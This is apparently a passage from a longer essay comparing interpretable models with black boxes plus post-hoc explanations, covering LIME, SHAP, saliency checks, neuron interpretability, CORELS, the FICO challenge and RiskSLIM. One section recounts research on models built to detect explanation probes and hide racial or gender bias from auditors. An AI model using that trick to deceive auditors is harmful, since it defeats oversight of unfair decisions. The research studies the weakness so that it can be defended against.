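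A smaller class doesn't always have that advantage. A class with an enormous VC dimension may behave like a small one on the data that actually occur, and then restricting it barely reduces estimation error. Estimation error can also shrink faster, in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), if the best model in a class makes almost no errors. Here C measures the capacity of the class. Ignoring constants, suppose a black box with C = 100 can fit the true pattern perfectly, while a readable class with C = 10 can't. With 10,000 cases, the black box has an estimation error of about 1% despite being more flexible, compared with about 3% for the readable class. Problems like Holte's chess endgames, where a perfect rule exists but no rule based on a single column comes close, may fit this pattern. Court records don't, because no model predicts reoffending almost perfectly.

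An interpretable model can also take more computing time to find, even when it is just as accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three groups of conditions, such as "(smoker and over 60) or (diabetic and not on insulin) or (previous stroke)". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm can reliably find a good rule in this form without the computing time becoming unmanageable as the number of columns grows. But every such rule is equivalent to a long list of three-part clauses that must all hold, such as "smoker or diabetic or previous stroke", and a computer can learn that list efficiently if some rule fits the data perfectly. A person can read the short rule but not the list, since 20 yes-or-no columns already give 64,000 possible clauses.

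Their analysis rests on simplifying assumptions, most of which they acknowledge. It assumes that each model is either interpretable or not, that everyone agrees on which, and that this judgement doesn't depend on the training data. It also assumes a fixed dataset, so the inequality between H and H_I applies only to models fitted to the same data. This leaves out cases like Con Edison, where engineers made repairs to the records that Rudin credits to readable models.

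*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) builds on this treatment and says that a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Whether that happens depends on where one sets the threshold for "accurate", a choice that can't be settled mathematically. If a rule list is half a point less accurate than the best black box, there is a trade-off for someone who tolerates no loss, but not for someone who tolerates a one-point loss.

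### What half a percentage point is worth

The half-point difference in accuracy between the rule list and COMPAS amounted to three or four people in the Broward County test set, but would be 5,000 people over a million decisions. A difference too small to notice in a typical benchmark could mean thousands of missed diagnoses in a national screening programme.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the moral case for putting accuracy first. In a 2019 essay on medicine, he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood is still poorly understood. Doctors rely on these drugs because experience and trials show that they help. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing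 more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, a theory that clinical trials eventually showed to be false. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He limits this conclusion to cases where nobody has given concrete assurance of benefits that would offset the lost accuracy.

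Some patients may agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

The figure of 5,000 is a net figure. If the two models disagree about 10% of people, they disagree 100,000 times in a million decisions. The black box is right in 52,500 of those cases and the readable model in 47,500. Choosing the black box prevents 5,000 errors on balance, but it also gives a wrong answer to 47,500 people whom the readable model would have got right. A hospital also has to know that the half-point lead is real. At that rate of disagreement, it takes about 16,000 test cases before a half-point lead is twice its standard error. Many medical datasets are smaller, so a hospital may have no good evidence about which model would make fewer errors.

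### Accuracy on a test and accuracy in use

The usual reply to London is that patients benefit from accuracy in the clinic, which a test set doesn't measure. Test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases and have been cleaned the same way. Breiman himself noted that the theory behind algorithmic methods assumes only that the data are independent draws from a single distribution, and Dziugaite and colleagues make that assumption too. If a hospital starts admitting different patients, the larger class still contains a model at least as accurate for them as any interpretable one. But the developer chose the black box to suit the old patients, and it is not guaranteed to keep its lead on the new ones.

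Catching a few data-entry errors can also be enough to erase a black box's half-point lead in accuracy. Suppose a black box has an error rate of 10.0% on clean records and a readable model has one of 10.5%. Staff mistype an input in 2% of records, and half of those mistakes turn a right answer into a wrong one, which adds one percentage point to each model's error rate. If people using the readable model can see which input drove the answer, and so catch half of the harmful mistakes, its error rate is 11.0%, the same as the black box's. These numbers are invented, and whether people would really catch half would have to be measured.

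Hatherley and colleagues focus on how people respond to predictions. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. This is most common when users are experts, have seen the system make a mistake, or find it opaque. For example, suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone. If she follows a 90% accurate black box in 60% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, she will be right 86% of the time. If she instead follows an 88% accurate readable model in 90% of cases, she will be right 87.2% of the time. Hatherley and colleagues add that designers have reason to accommodate the doctor's preference even if it is mere prejudice, because a tool can't help if she ignores it.

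I think this reply succeeds against anyone who would choose a model on test accuracy alone, but London wouldn't quite do that. He wants developers to check a system on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. He would also limit each system to the uses for which it has passed, as regulators do with drugs. Such a trial would capture the effects of mistyped inputs, unfamiliar patients and doctors who ignore the advice, and if the readable model did better, London would have to prefer it. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits to medicine. The two sides differ mainly over what a hospital should do before it has trial results. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most technically accurate medical systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients.

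## Explaining a black box after training

A hospital that wants both a black box's accuracy and reasons for its outputs can keep the model and add a post-hoc explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, accept that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, so they try to explain these models instead of replacing them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, want an explanation method that works on any model, so that it will also work on future classifiers.

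### LIME: a straight line near one case

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. It makes no attempt to describe the whole black box, only how the black box behaves near a single case. To explain why a classifier assigned a message to an atheism newsgroup and not a Christian one, LIME takes these steps:

1. List the parts of the case that a person would recognise, here the words in the message. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.
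2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few parts, such as ten words.

The linear model minimises

sum over copies of exp(−distance² / σ²) × (black box's output − linear model's output)²,

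where σ controls how quickly the weights shrink. The user sees a short list of words, with a number showing how strongly each one pushed the prediction one way or the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether such lists are accurate by applying LIME to models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME found over 90% of the words these models used. They also point out that LIME must fail in some cases. No selection of patches can explain a classifier that labels every sepia photograph "retro", and a straight line poorly describes a model that bends sharply even near the case in question. The copies are random, so a second run can produce a different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

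### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee, takes the difference between a model's output for one person and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. An input's share is its average change over every possible order.

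Suppose a bank's model predicts default using only whether an applicant has recently missed a payment and whether they have just started a new job. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have a new job, and the two factors are independent. The model gives a 50% risk to anyone with at least one factor and 10% to everyone else, so its average output is 40%. One applicant has both factors.

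If we learn about the missed payment first, the expected output rises from 40% to 50%, and the new job then adds nothing. In the other order, the new job adds 10 points and the missed payment adds nothing. Each factor contributes the average over the two orders, (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points, and 40 + 5 + 5 gives the model's output of 50%.

For M inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

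where S runs over every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in S. With two inputs, the factorials give each order a weight of one half. With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets, so in practice SHAP usually has to approximate.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction among the inputs that satisfies three properties. The contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and if a model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before in every combination with the other inputs, its contribution does not fall. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one replaces its distance weights with a particular set. With LIME's usual weights, at least one of the properties can fail.

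### What a list of contributions leaves out

The proof that SHAP is unique can make its numbers look more informative than they are. Suppose a second bank's model starts at 30% and adds 10 points for each factor. Its average output is also 40%, and each factor adds 5 points to that average, whichever factor is counted first.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with both factors | 50% | 50% |
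| Risk with a missed payment only | 50% | 40% |
| Risk with a new job only | 50% | 40% |
| Risk with neither | 10% | 30% |
| SHAP contribution of each factor, for someone with both | +5 | +5 |

If both banks refuse anyone above 45%, an applicant with both factors who clears the missed payment from their record will get a loan from the second bank but not the first. The SHAP explanations are identical, so the applicant can't use them to work out which bank to go back to.

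Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2024. For reasonably flexible models, a large family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. They also found a simple remedy, which is to run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer the specific question. In the loan example, one extra run is enough. This helps the case for keeping the black box, at least for people who can run it, but rejected applicants usually can't.

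Explanation methods can also disagree with each other. In the first bank's model, removing either factor alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one input at a time gives both factors zero. SHAP gives them 5 points each. If LIME makes its copies by removing factors, it gives each one between 0 and 20 points, depending on σ. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022, after finding that popular methods often explained the same prediction differently and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. All of these numbers are correct, since each measures something different, but a loan officer who sees only one list can't tell how much it depends on the choice of method.

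### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin objects to this approach because an explanation that always matched the black box's predictions could replace the black box. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that we can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The argument that a perfect explanation makes the black box unnecessary works when the explanation covers the whole model. If a small tree gives the same output as the black box for every possible applicant, the bank should use the tree. Some researchers train readable models to imitate black boxes and then deploy those models in their place. The argument fails for an explanation of a single prediction. In the tree with 32,768 leaves, one applicant's path explains that applicant's decision exactly, but it can't replace the tree because it reveals almost nothing about how the tree treats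 anyone else.

Contrary to what the other half of the argument assumes, the bank can find out which explanations are wrong. It has the black box's output for every applicant, so it can compare that output with the explanation's and withhold the explanation whenever they differ. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest estimating how well each LIME explanation fits and showing the user the estimate.

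Rudin's better objection is that two models can agree on every output for different reasons. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions, which would make it look as if the first model rated people high-risk because they are black. She thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

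SHAP can go wrong in the same way. A model might give a 60% risk to people with more than three prior offences and 20% to everyone else. Its average output is 36%, but in one racial group, where more people have long records, the average is 44%. For a member of that group with more than three priors, learning their race first raises the expected output by 8 points, while learning it after the priors adds nothing. SHAP averages the two and gives race a contribution of 4 points, even though the model doesn't use race. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this way, but they also allow a common simplification that treats the inputs as independent, which correctly gives race a contribution of zero.

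Rudin proposes calling these methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The new name would remove much of the confusion. A summary that is right 90% of the time may be useful to a developer, but a defendant who asks why the model labelled him high-risk still wouldn't have an answer.

### A biased model that passes inspection

Treating inputs as independent creates a different problem. To estimate what the model would predict without someone's age, SHAP fills in ages from other people's records, which can produce a 19-year-old with 25 prior offences. LIME's altered copies can be just as unrealistic. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that detects artificial cases and behaves differently on them.

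In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such models. They started with classifiers that predicted the outcome from race alone on the COMPAS data and a dataset about crime in different communities, and from gender alone on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. They then added a component that detects artificial cases and switches to a harmless rule based on inputs such as a made-up column unrelated to the outcome. Real people still got a decision based on race or gender, while LIME and SHAP mostly received outputs from the harmless rule.

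Slack and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often each input ranked among the three most important in the explanations. They report that the models hid their biases from both methods. Researchers have since tried to defend against these attacks, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

The experiment doesn't show that LIME and SHAP mislead people about ordinary models, which aren't built to treat artificial cases differently from real ones. It matters most when the seller of a model wants to pass an audit. Even without an explanation method, the auditor could detect this model's use of race by comparing its decisions for real people who have similar records but differ in race. If the model were a published rule list, anyone could see the condition on race.

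### Saliency maps of untrained networks

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered for the prediction. The simplest version calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's score for a label such as "bird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. People often judge these maps by whether they highlight the bird.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until the whole network was random. A map that explains the network should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

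Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM did change when layers of the network were randomised. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. In maps from two other methods, a person could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the positive and negative signs were unrelated to the original ones. One of these two methods multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Black background pixels have a value of zero, so they stay zero in the map, and the outline of a handwritten digit remains visible whatever the network does.

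In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95% accurate on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit. The maps that changed least also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network.

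*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed, pointing out that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. If it contains two, such as a digit and a shape, the map for a network trained to recognise the digit should differ from the map for a network trained to recognise the shape. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients.

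So failing the original test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing either test is also weak evidence for a method, because it shows only that the map depends on the network. Nobody knows what the correct map would be. Even a correct map would show which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same for a single photograph.

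### Finding bugs

Explanations don't have to meet these standards to be useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and then showed the same predictions with LIME explanations:

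| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers planted an obvious fault. They also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. But the explanation only has to suggest what to test, and a student who suspects the snow can easily check by giving the model a photograph of a wolf on grass.

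The newsgroup classifier had an unintended fault. It was 94.0% accurate on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. When the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. In another experiment, online workers with no knowledge of machine learning used LIME to choose words to delete. Three rounds of deletions, which took about 11 minutes in total, also improved accuracy on the web pages.

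A defender of interpretable models would reply that logistic regression on the same words would have revealed "Posting" in its list of weights, with no need for a second method to explain the model and no need to check that method. That seems right for word counts and most tabular data. The weights are much less helpful with photographs, because people can't interpret the weight on a single pixel.

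### Reading the network's own parts

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the parts inside a neural network and how they work together. They find out what a part responds to, then alter it and check whether the output changes as expected. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic boosted a part of their language model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. The experiment provided evidence that fitting a second model to Claude's answers could not, and this evidence partly answers Rudin's objection that an explanation may agree with a model for the wrong reasons.

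The main obstacle has been that single neurons, the small units of a network, often seem to respond to unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this polysemanticity and study how it can arise when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the neurons' activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They extracted many readable features from a small language model. But a sparse autoencoder is an approximation fitted after training, so it may also misrepresent the original network. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the field, cites the AxBench benchmark, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

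In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons in neural networks were mostly readable all along. One neuron in an image network fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata had helped make it a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail. In language models, he thinks neurons come to detect additional, related things, as when one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

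In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90% of "neuron poles", with another 7% doing two related jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

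With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the estimate of 70% depends mainly on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Someone who looks at enough pictures of cats and cars will probably find something the two have in common. A stricter test would use each description to predict which new inputs activate the neuron and repeat the exercise on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

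Even if he is right, a network with a clear label on every neuron would not be interpretable in the way a rule list is. It might be decomposable, in Lipton's terms, but nobody could work through 307,200 neurons to reach a prediction. Nanda is concerned that neurons act in combination, so one that detects pointed objects could help produce something different when it fires with others. Some researchers try to avoid this difficulty by training networks to be readable from the start.

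## Short rules and point scores in courts, lending and hospitals

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, but someone still has to show that it predicts well enough. People who think interpretability does not reduce accuracy usually cite a few worked cases. Three of the best known, all of which Rudin helped build, are a rule list for Broward County, a credit model from a 2018 competition and a score for predicting seizures in hospital.

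### Proving that a rule list is optimal

The Broward County list came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). When an older program such as CART gives a poor result, nobody can tell whether a better short model exists. Angelino and colleagues designed CORELS to answer that question. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

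where λ is the charge for each rule. For the court data they set λ at 0.005. An extra rule is then worth adding only if it corrects more than half a percentage point of the training cases, which is about 31 people out of 6,217.

CORELS starts with about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", which can form 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. Checking every list would take too long, so the algorithm works mainly by ruling out lists without checking them.

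CORELS keeps the best list it has found so far and builds others from the top down. Later rules apply only to cases that the earlier rules did not cover, so they cannot undo an earlier mistake. No list can therefore score lower than the mistakes of its opening rules plus the penalty for those rules. For example, the best list so far might have three rules and get 33.5% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If another pair of opening rules already gets 34.5% of all cases wrong, no list that starts with that pair can score below 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355. CORELS then discards the pair, along with about 1.7 million five-rule lists that start with it.

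Computer scientists call this method branch and bound. CORELS adds further shortcuts. For example, if several openings use the same conditions in different orders, it keeps only the best order. Once it has checked or discarded every list, the best one it found must be optimal. It usually finds that list within seconds and proves it is optimal within about ten minutes.

The proof covers the training data, the chosen λ and lists made from those candidate conditions. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases or show how well a random forest could do. But if the optimal short list does badly, the proof rules out a poor search as the reason. Other researchers have built similar programs for small decision trees, including the trees that sometimes beat a 100-tree ensemble on the Florida data. Searching for the best tree is harder because there are far more trees of a given depth than rule lists.

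When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found the same list in all ten rounds of cross-validation:

- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. In 2018, Dressel and Farid used logistic regression to confirm that two inputs, age and prior convictions, are enough. Anyone can apply the list from memory but would need a calculator for the regression model.

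Angelino and colleagues also compared the longer list, which includes sex, with eight standard methods on the same data and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The results varied far more between test sets than between methods. Three of the eight are usually considered black boxes: random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, an early boosting method. These three were at a disadvantage because they ran on default settings and their inputs were 13 yes-or-no columns that put age into five bands. Without exact ages, a random forest has little room to improve on a short list.

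The results were less clear on a second task, in which the team used 29,595 New York police stops where officers frisked or searched someone to predict who was carrying a weapon. About 5% of people were. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost found the largest share of the weapons but raised the most false alarms. CORELS found fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms. The models can't be ranked without knowing how many needless searches finding one weapon would justify, so these results aren't evidence that CORELS matched the others.

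### A secret tool and a low ceiling

Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is limited evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because nobody outside the company that owns COMPAS can check how complicated it is. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a study of another risk tool, describes COMPAS as a product of the 1990s that turns 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10. Its developers started from an older checklist called the LSI-R, so COMPAS may well be closer to a checklist than to a neural network.

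The comparison with random forests avoids this problem but has another, because every method reaches about the same low accuracy on these data. Dressel and Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and prior offences. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Untrained people nearly matched the software, so perhaps the records hold too little information for any method to do much better than the others.

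CORELS measures part of this ceiling by counting people who have identical records but different outcomes, since every model must get some of them wrong. With 13 yes-or-no columns, thousands of people share a record with someone whose outcome was different. Adding up the unavoidable mistakes gives a minimum training error for any model with those inputs, whether it is a rule list or a deep network. Calculating that minimum could be a first step in judging whether a tie between models means much.

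Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. Under conditions close to the original, people were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. Only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. When predicting these arrests, COMPAS and the logistic regression were both right 89% of the time. A model that predicts "no" for everyone would also be right 89% of the time, so the tie is not evidence that the two predict violent crime equally well.

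They then turned to ranking, with data from a state where 9% of people returned to prison. Here the records covered ten more risk factors, including employment and drug use. The table gives the share of those who returned to prison whom each method placed in the riskier half:

| Ranked by | Share found in the riskier half |
|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 58% |
| LSI-R checklist | 74% |
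| Logistic regression | 80% |

Random ordering would find 50%. The extra inputs improved the logistic regression's ranking but hardly changed its yes-or-no accuracy, because almost nobody's risk was above 50%, so the best answer for almost everyone was still "no". The ceiling in Broward County therefore comes partly from the small number of columns and partly from using accuracy as the measure. Lin and colleagues used logistic regression, so their results don't show whether a black box would have gained more from the richer records.

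A short rule list also has the practical disadvantage of sorting defendants into only two groups. A parole office that can supervise only the riskiest tenth of its cases needs to rank them.

The readability of the list helped clarify the argument about race. Both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Because the list uses only age, sex and prior offences, Angelino and colleagues could suggest a reason, though it doesn't make either model fair. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

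### The FICO challenge

Credit records are a harder test for interpretable models. In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home and asked researchers for an explainable model of default. Each record has 23 inputs and shows whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did.

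The guidelines asked for explanations, which a team could have produced for a black box. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, submitted a readable model instead. The team, centred on Duke, expected to lose no accuracy because each of the 23 inputs already meant something. Their "two-layer additive risk model" works as follows:

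1. Sort the inputs into ten groups, such as those about the length of someone's credit history.
2. Give each input a number of points according to the range it falls in.
3. Add up the points in each group and convert the total into a probability of default.
4. Multiply the ten probabilities by their weights, add them up and convert the result into a final probability.

For example, one group contains only the "external risk estimate", a figure that combines several markers of risk, where higher is safer:

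| Applicant's estimate | Points towards default (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Under 64 | 1.80 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.02 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.27 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.33 |
| Over 80 | −1.09 |

The team constrained the model so that the points can only fall as the estimate rises. Lenders need this kind of constraint because without it, a model might penalise someone for having a longer credit history, which would be hard to explain and could break fair-lending rules.

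A later paper by the team gives the full comparison. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, ran each standard method twice, once on the original inputs and once on the yes-or-no inputs they had made by cutting each column into ranges. These are some of the results from ten-fold cross-validation:

| Model | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, ranges | AUC, ranges |
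|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model was the most accurate, but it classified only six more people correctly than XGBoost in a test set of 1,000, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. As the two accuracy columns show, cutting the inputs into ranges made a larger difference. It improved logistic regression by 3.2 points, while replacing logistic regression with the additive model added only 0.7. This fits Rudin's view that preparing the data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

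XGBoost's gain of 2.3 points is a little suspicious, though, because boosted trees choose their own cut-offs as they grow, and ready-made ones shouldn't help them much. Its settings probably did not suit the original data, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher both with and without the ready-made cut-offs. Chen and colleagues showed that their model was not measurably less accurate than the black boxes they ran, but a better-tuned black box could still be more accurate.

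Even so, this is better evidence than the Broward County tie. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right about half the time. The additive model beat that baseline by roughly 24 percentage points, about twice the gain of the rule list in Florida. Screening had also kept only applicants at risk of default, which left fewer obvious cases to make all the models look alike.

The model is less readable than a rule list. It is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but it has 23 inputs, each divided into several ranges, so nobody could run it in their head. The team built an online display that shows every step of the calculation, and added statements of the kind Rudin prefers to call summaries. One summary is that the model predicted high risk for all 700 past applicants with an external estimate below 63 and a revolving debt figure above 73.

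FICO's experts assessed the entry and gave it the company's Recognition Award. Chen and colleagues were unsure that FICO would want to use such a model, because they suspected that a company might prefer a "secret sauce". They thought they had perhaps served FICO's customers better than they had served FICO.

### Choosing whole-number points

Doctors have long used point scores that need no computer. A panel of experts chose the points for one of them, CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6.

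Other scores come from rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers. Rounding can discard important information. If three warning signs each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero and drop out of the score, even though together they multiply a patient's odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid this by searching directly for the best whole numbers. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

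average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + C₀ × number of terms with non-zero points.

Here sᵢ is patient i's total, including a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The points must be whole numbers within a range such as −5 to 5. The patient's predicted risk is 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ)).

The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which is largest for confident mistakes. If a patient has a seizure, a predicted risk of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, 50% adds 0.69 and 10% adds 2.30. A model with a low loss therefore tends to give risks that match what happens and to rank patients well. The second part removes any term that doesn't reduce the average loss by at least C₀. Users can add other requirements, such as a limit of five terms.

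The search resembles branch and bound. The loss is shaped like a bowl, so a flat sheet that touches it at one spot lies below it everywhere else. Many such sheets together roughly copy the bowl from below, and the lowest spot on the copy can't be higher than the lowest spot on the bowl. RiskSLIM keeps adding sheets and splitting up the range of possible points until the loss of the best score it has found matches the lowest value on the copy. On an artificial problem with 20 inputs and 50,000 cases, an older method still had only a poor score after six hours, while RiskSLIM had a good score after nine minutes and the optimal one after about four hours.

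Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six public datasets against six ways of rounding a logistic regression. With at most five terms, RiskSLIM had the most accurate risk estimates on five of the six datasets and the highest AUC also on five. These results show how much accuracy careless rounding loses. They don't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because all the methods compared produce point scores.

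*FasterRisk* (2022) gives up the proof of optimality to run faster. It first fits a pool of different models with decimal weights and few terms, then multiplies each model's weights by various numbers and rounds the results to whole numbers. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 become exactly 1, 1 and 2 when multiplied by 2.5, and dividing the patient's total by 2.5 recovers the original risk. The program produces a collection of good scores from the Rashomon set within minutes, so a doctor can reject one that makes no medical sense and pick another.

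### Scoring a patient for seizures

Many seizures in intensive care have no visible signs, and doctors can detect them only by recording the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Continuous recording needs equipment and trained staff that many hospitals lack, as *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* points out, so it helps to know early which patients need it. Aaron Struck and colleagues published a score for this in 2017, which they had built with RiskSLIM. The name 2HELPS2B is a reminder of its six items:

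| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic-type discharges | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns that are confined to one side, or independent on each side | 1 |
| Sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient who has had a seizure before and whose EEG shows isolated discharges and brief rhythmic bursts has a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The constant in this score is −3, so the risk is 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 4)), or 73%. Without the rhythmic bursts, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%. Staff don't have to calculate the risk because the score comes with a short table, which runs from under 5% for a total of 0 to about 95% for 6 or more.

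Struck and colleagues used more than 5,000 recordings and reported an AUC of about 0.82, with predicted risks that differed from observed risks by less than three percentage points on average. Other hospitals have since tried the score. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine recordings from one unit in Taiwan. Doctors had ordered more than three quarters of these because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness. Seizures are likely to be more common in this group than among patients in general, so a hospital would need to recheck the predicted risks before relying on them.

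An AUC of 0.82 makes the score useful, but it isn't evidence that the score is as accurate as a black box would be. Testing that would require fitting a black box to the same six findings and comparing the two. A more demanding test would compare the score with a network trained on the raw EEG signal, which might pick up things that a specialist's labels leave out.

### Reviews of clinical prediction

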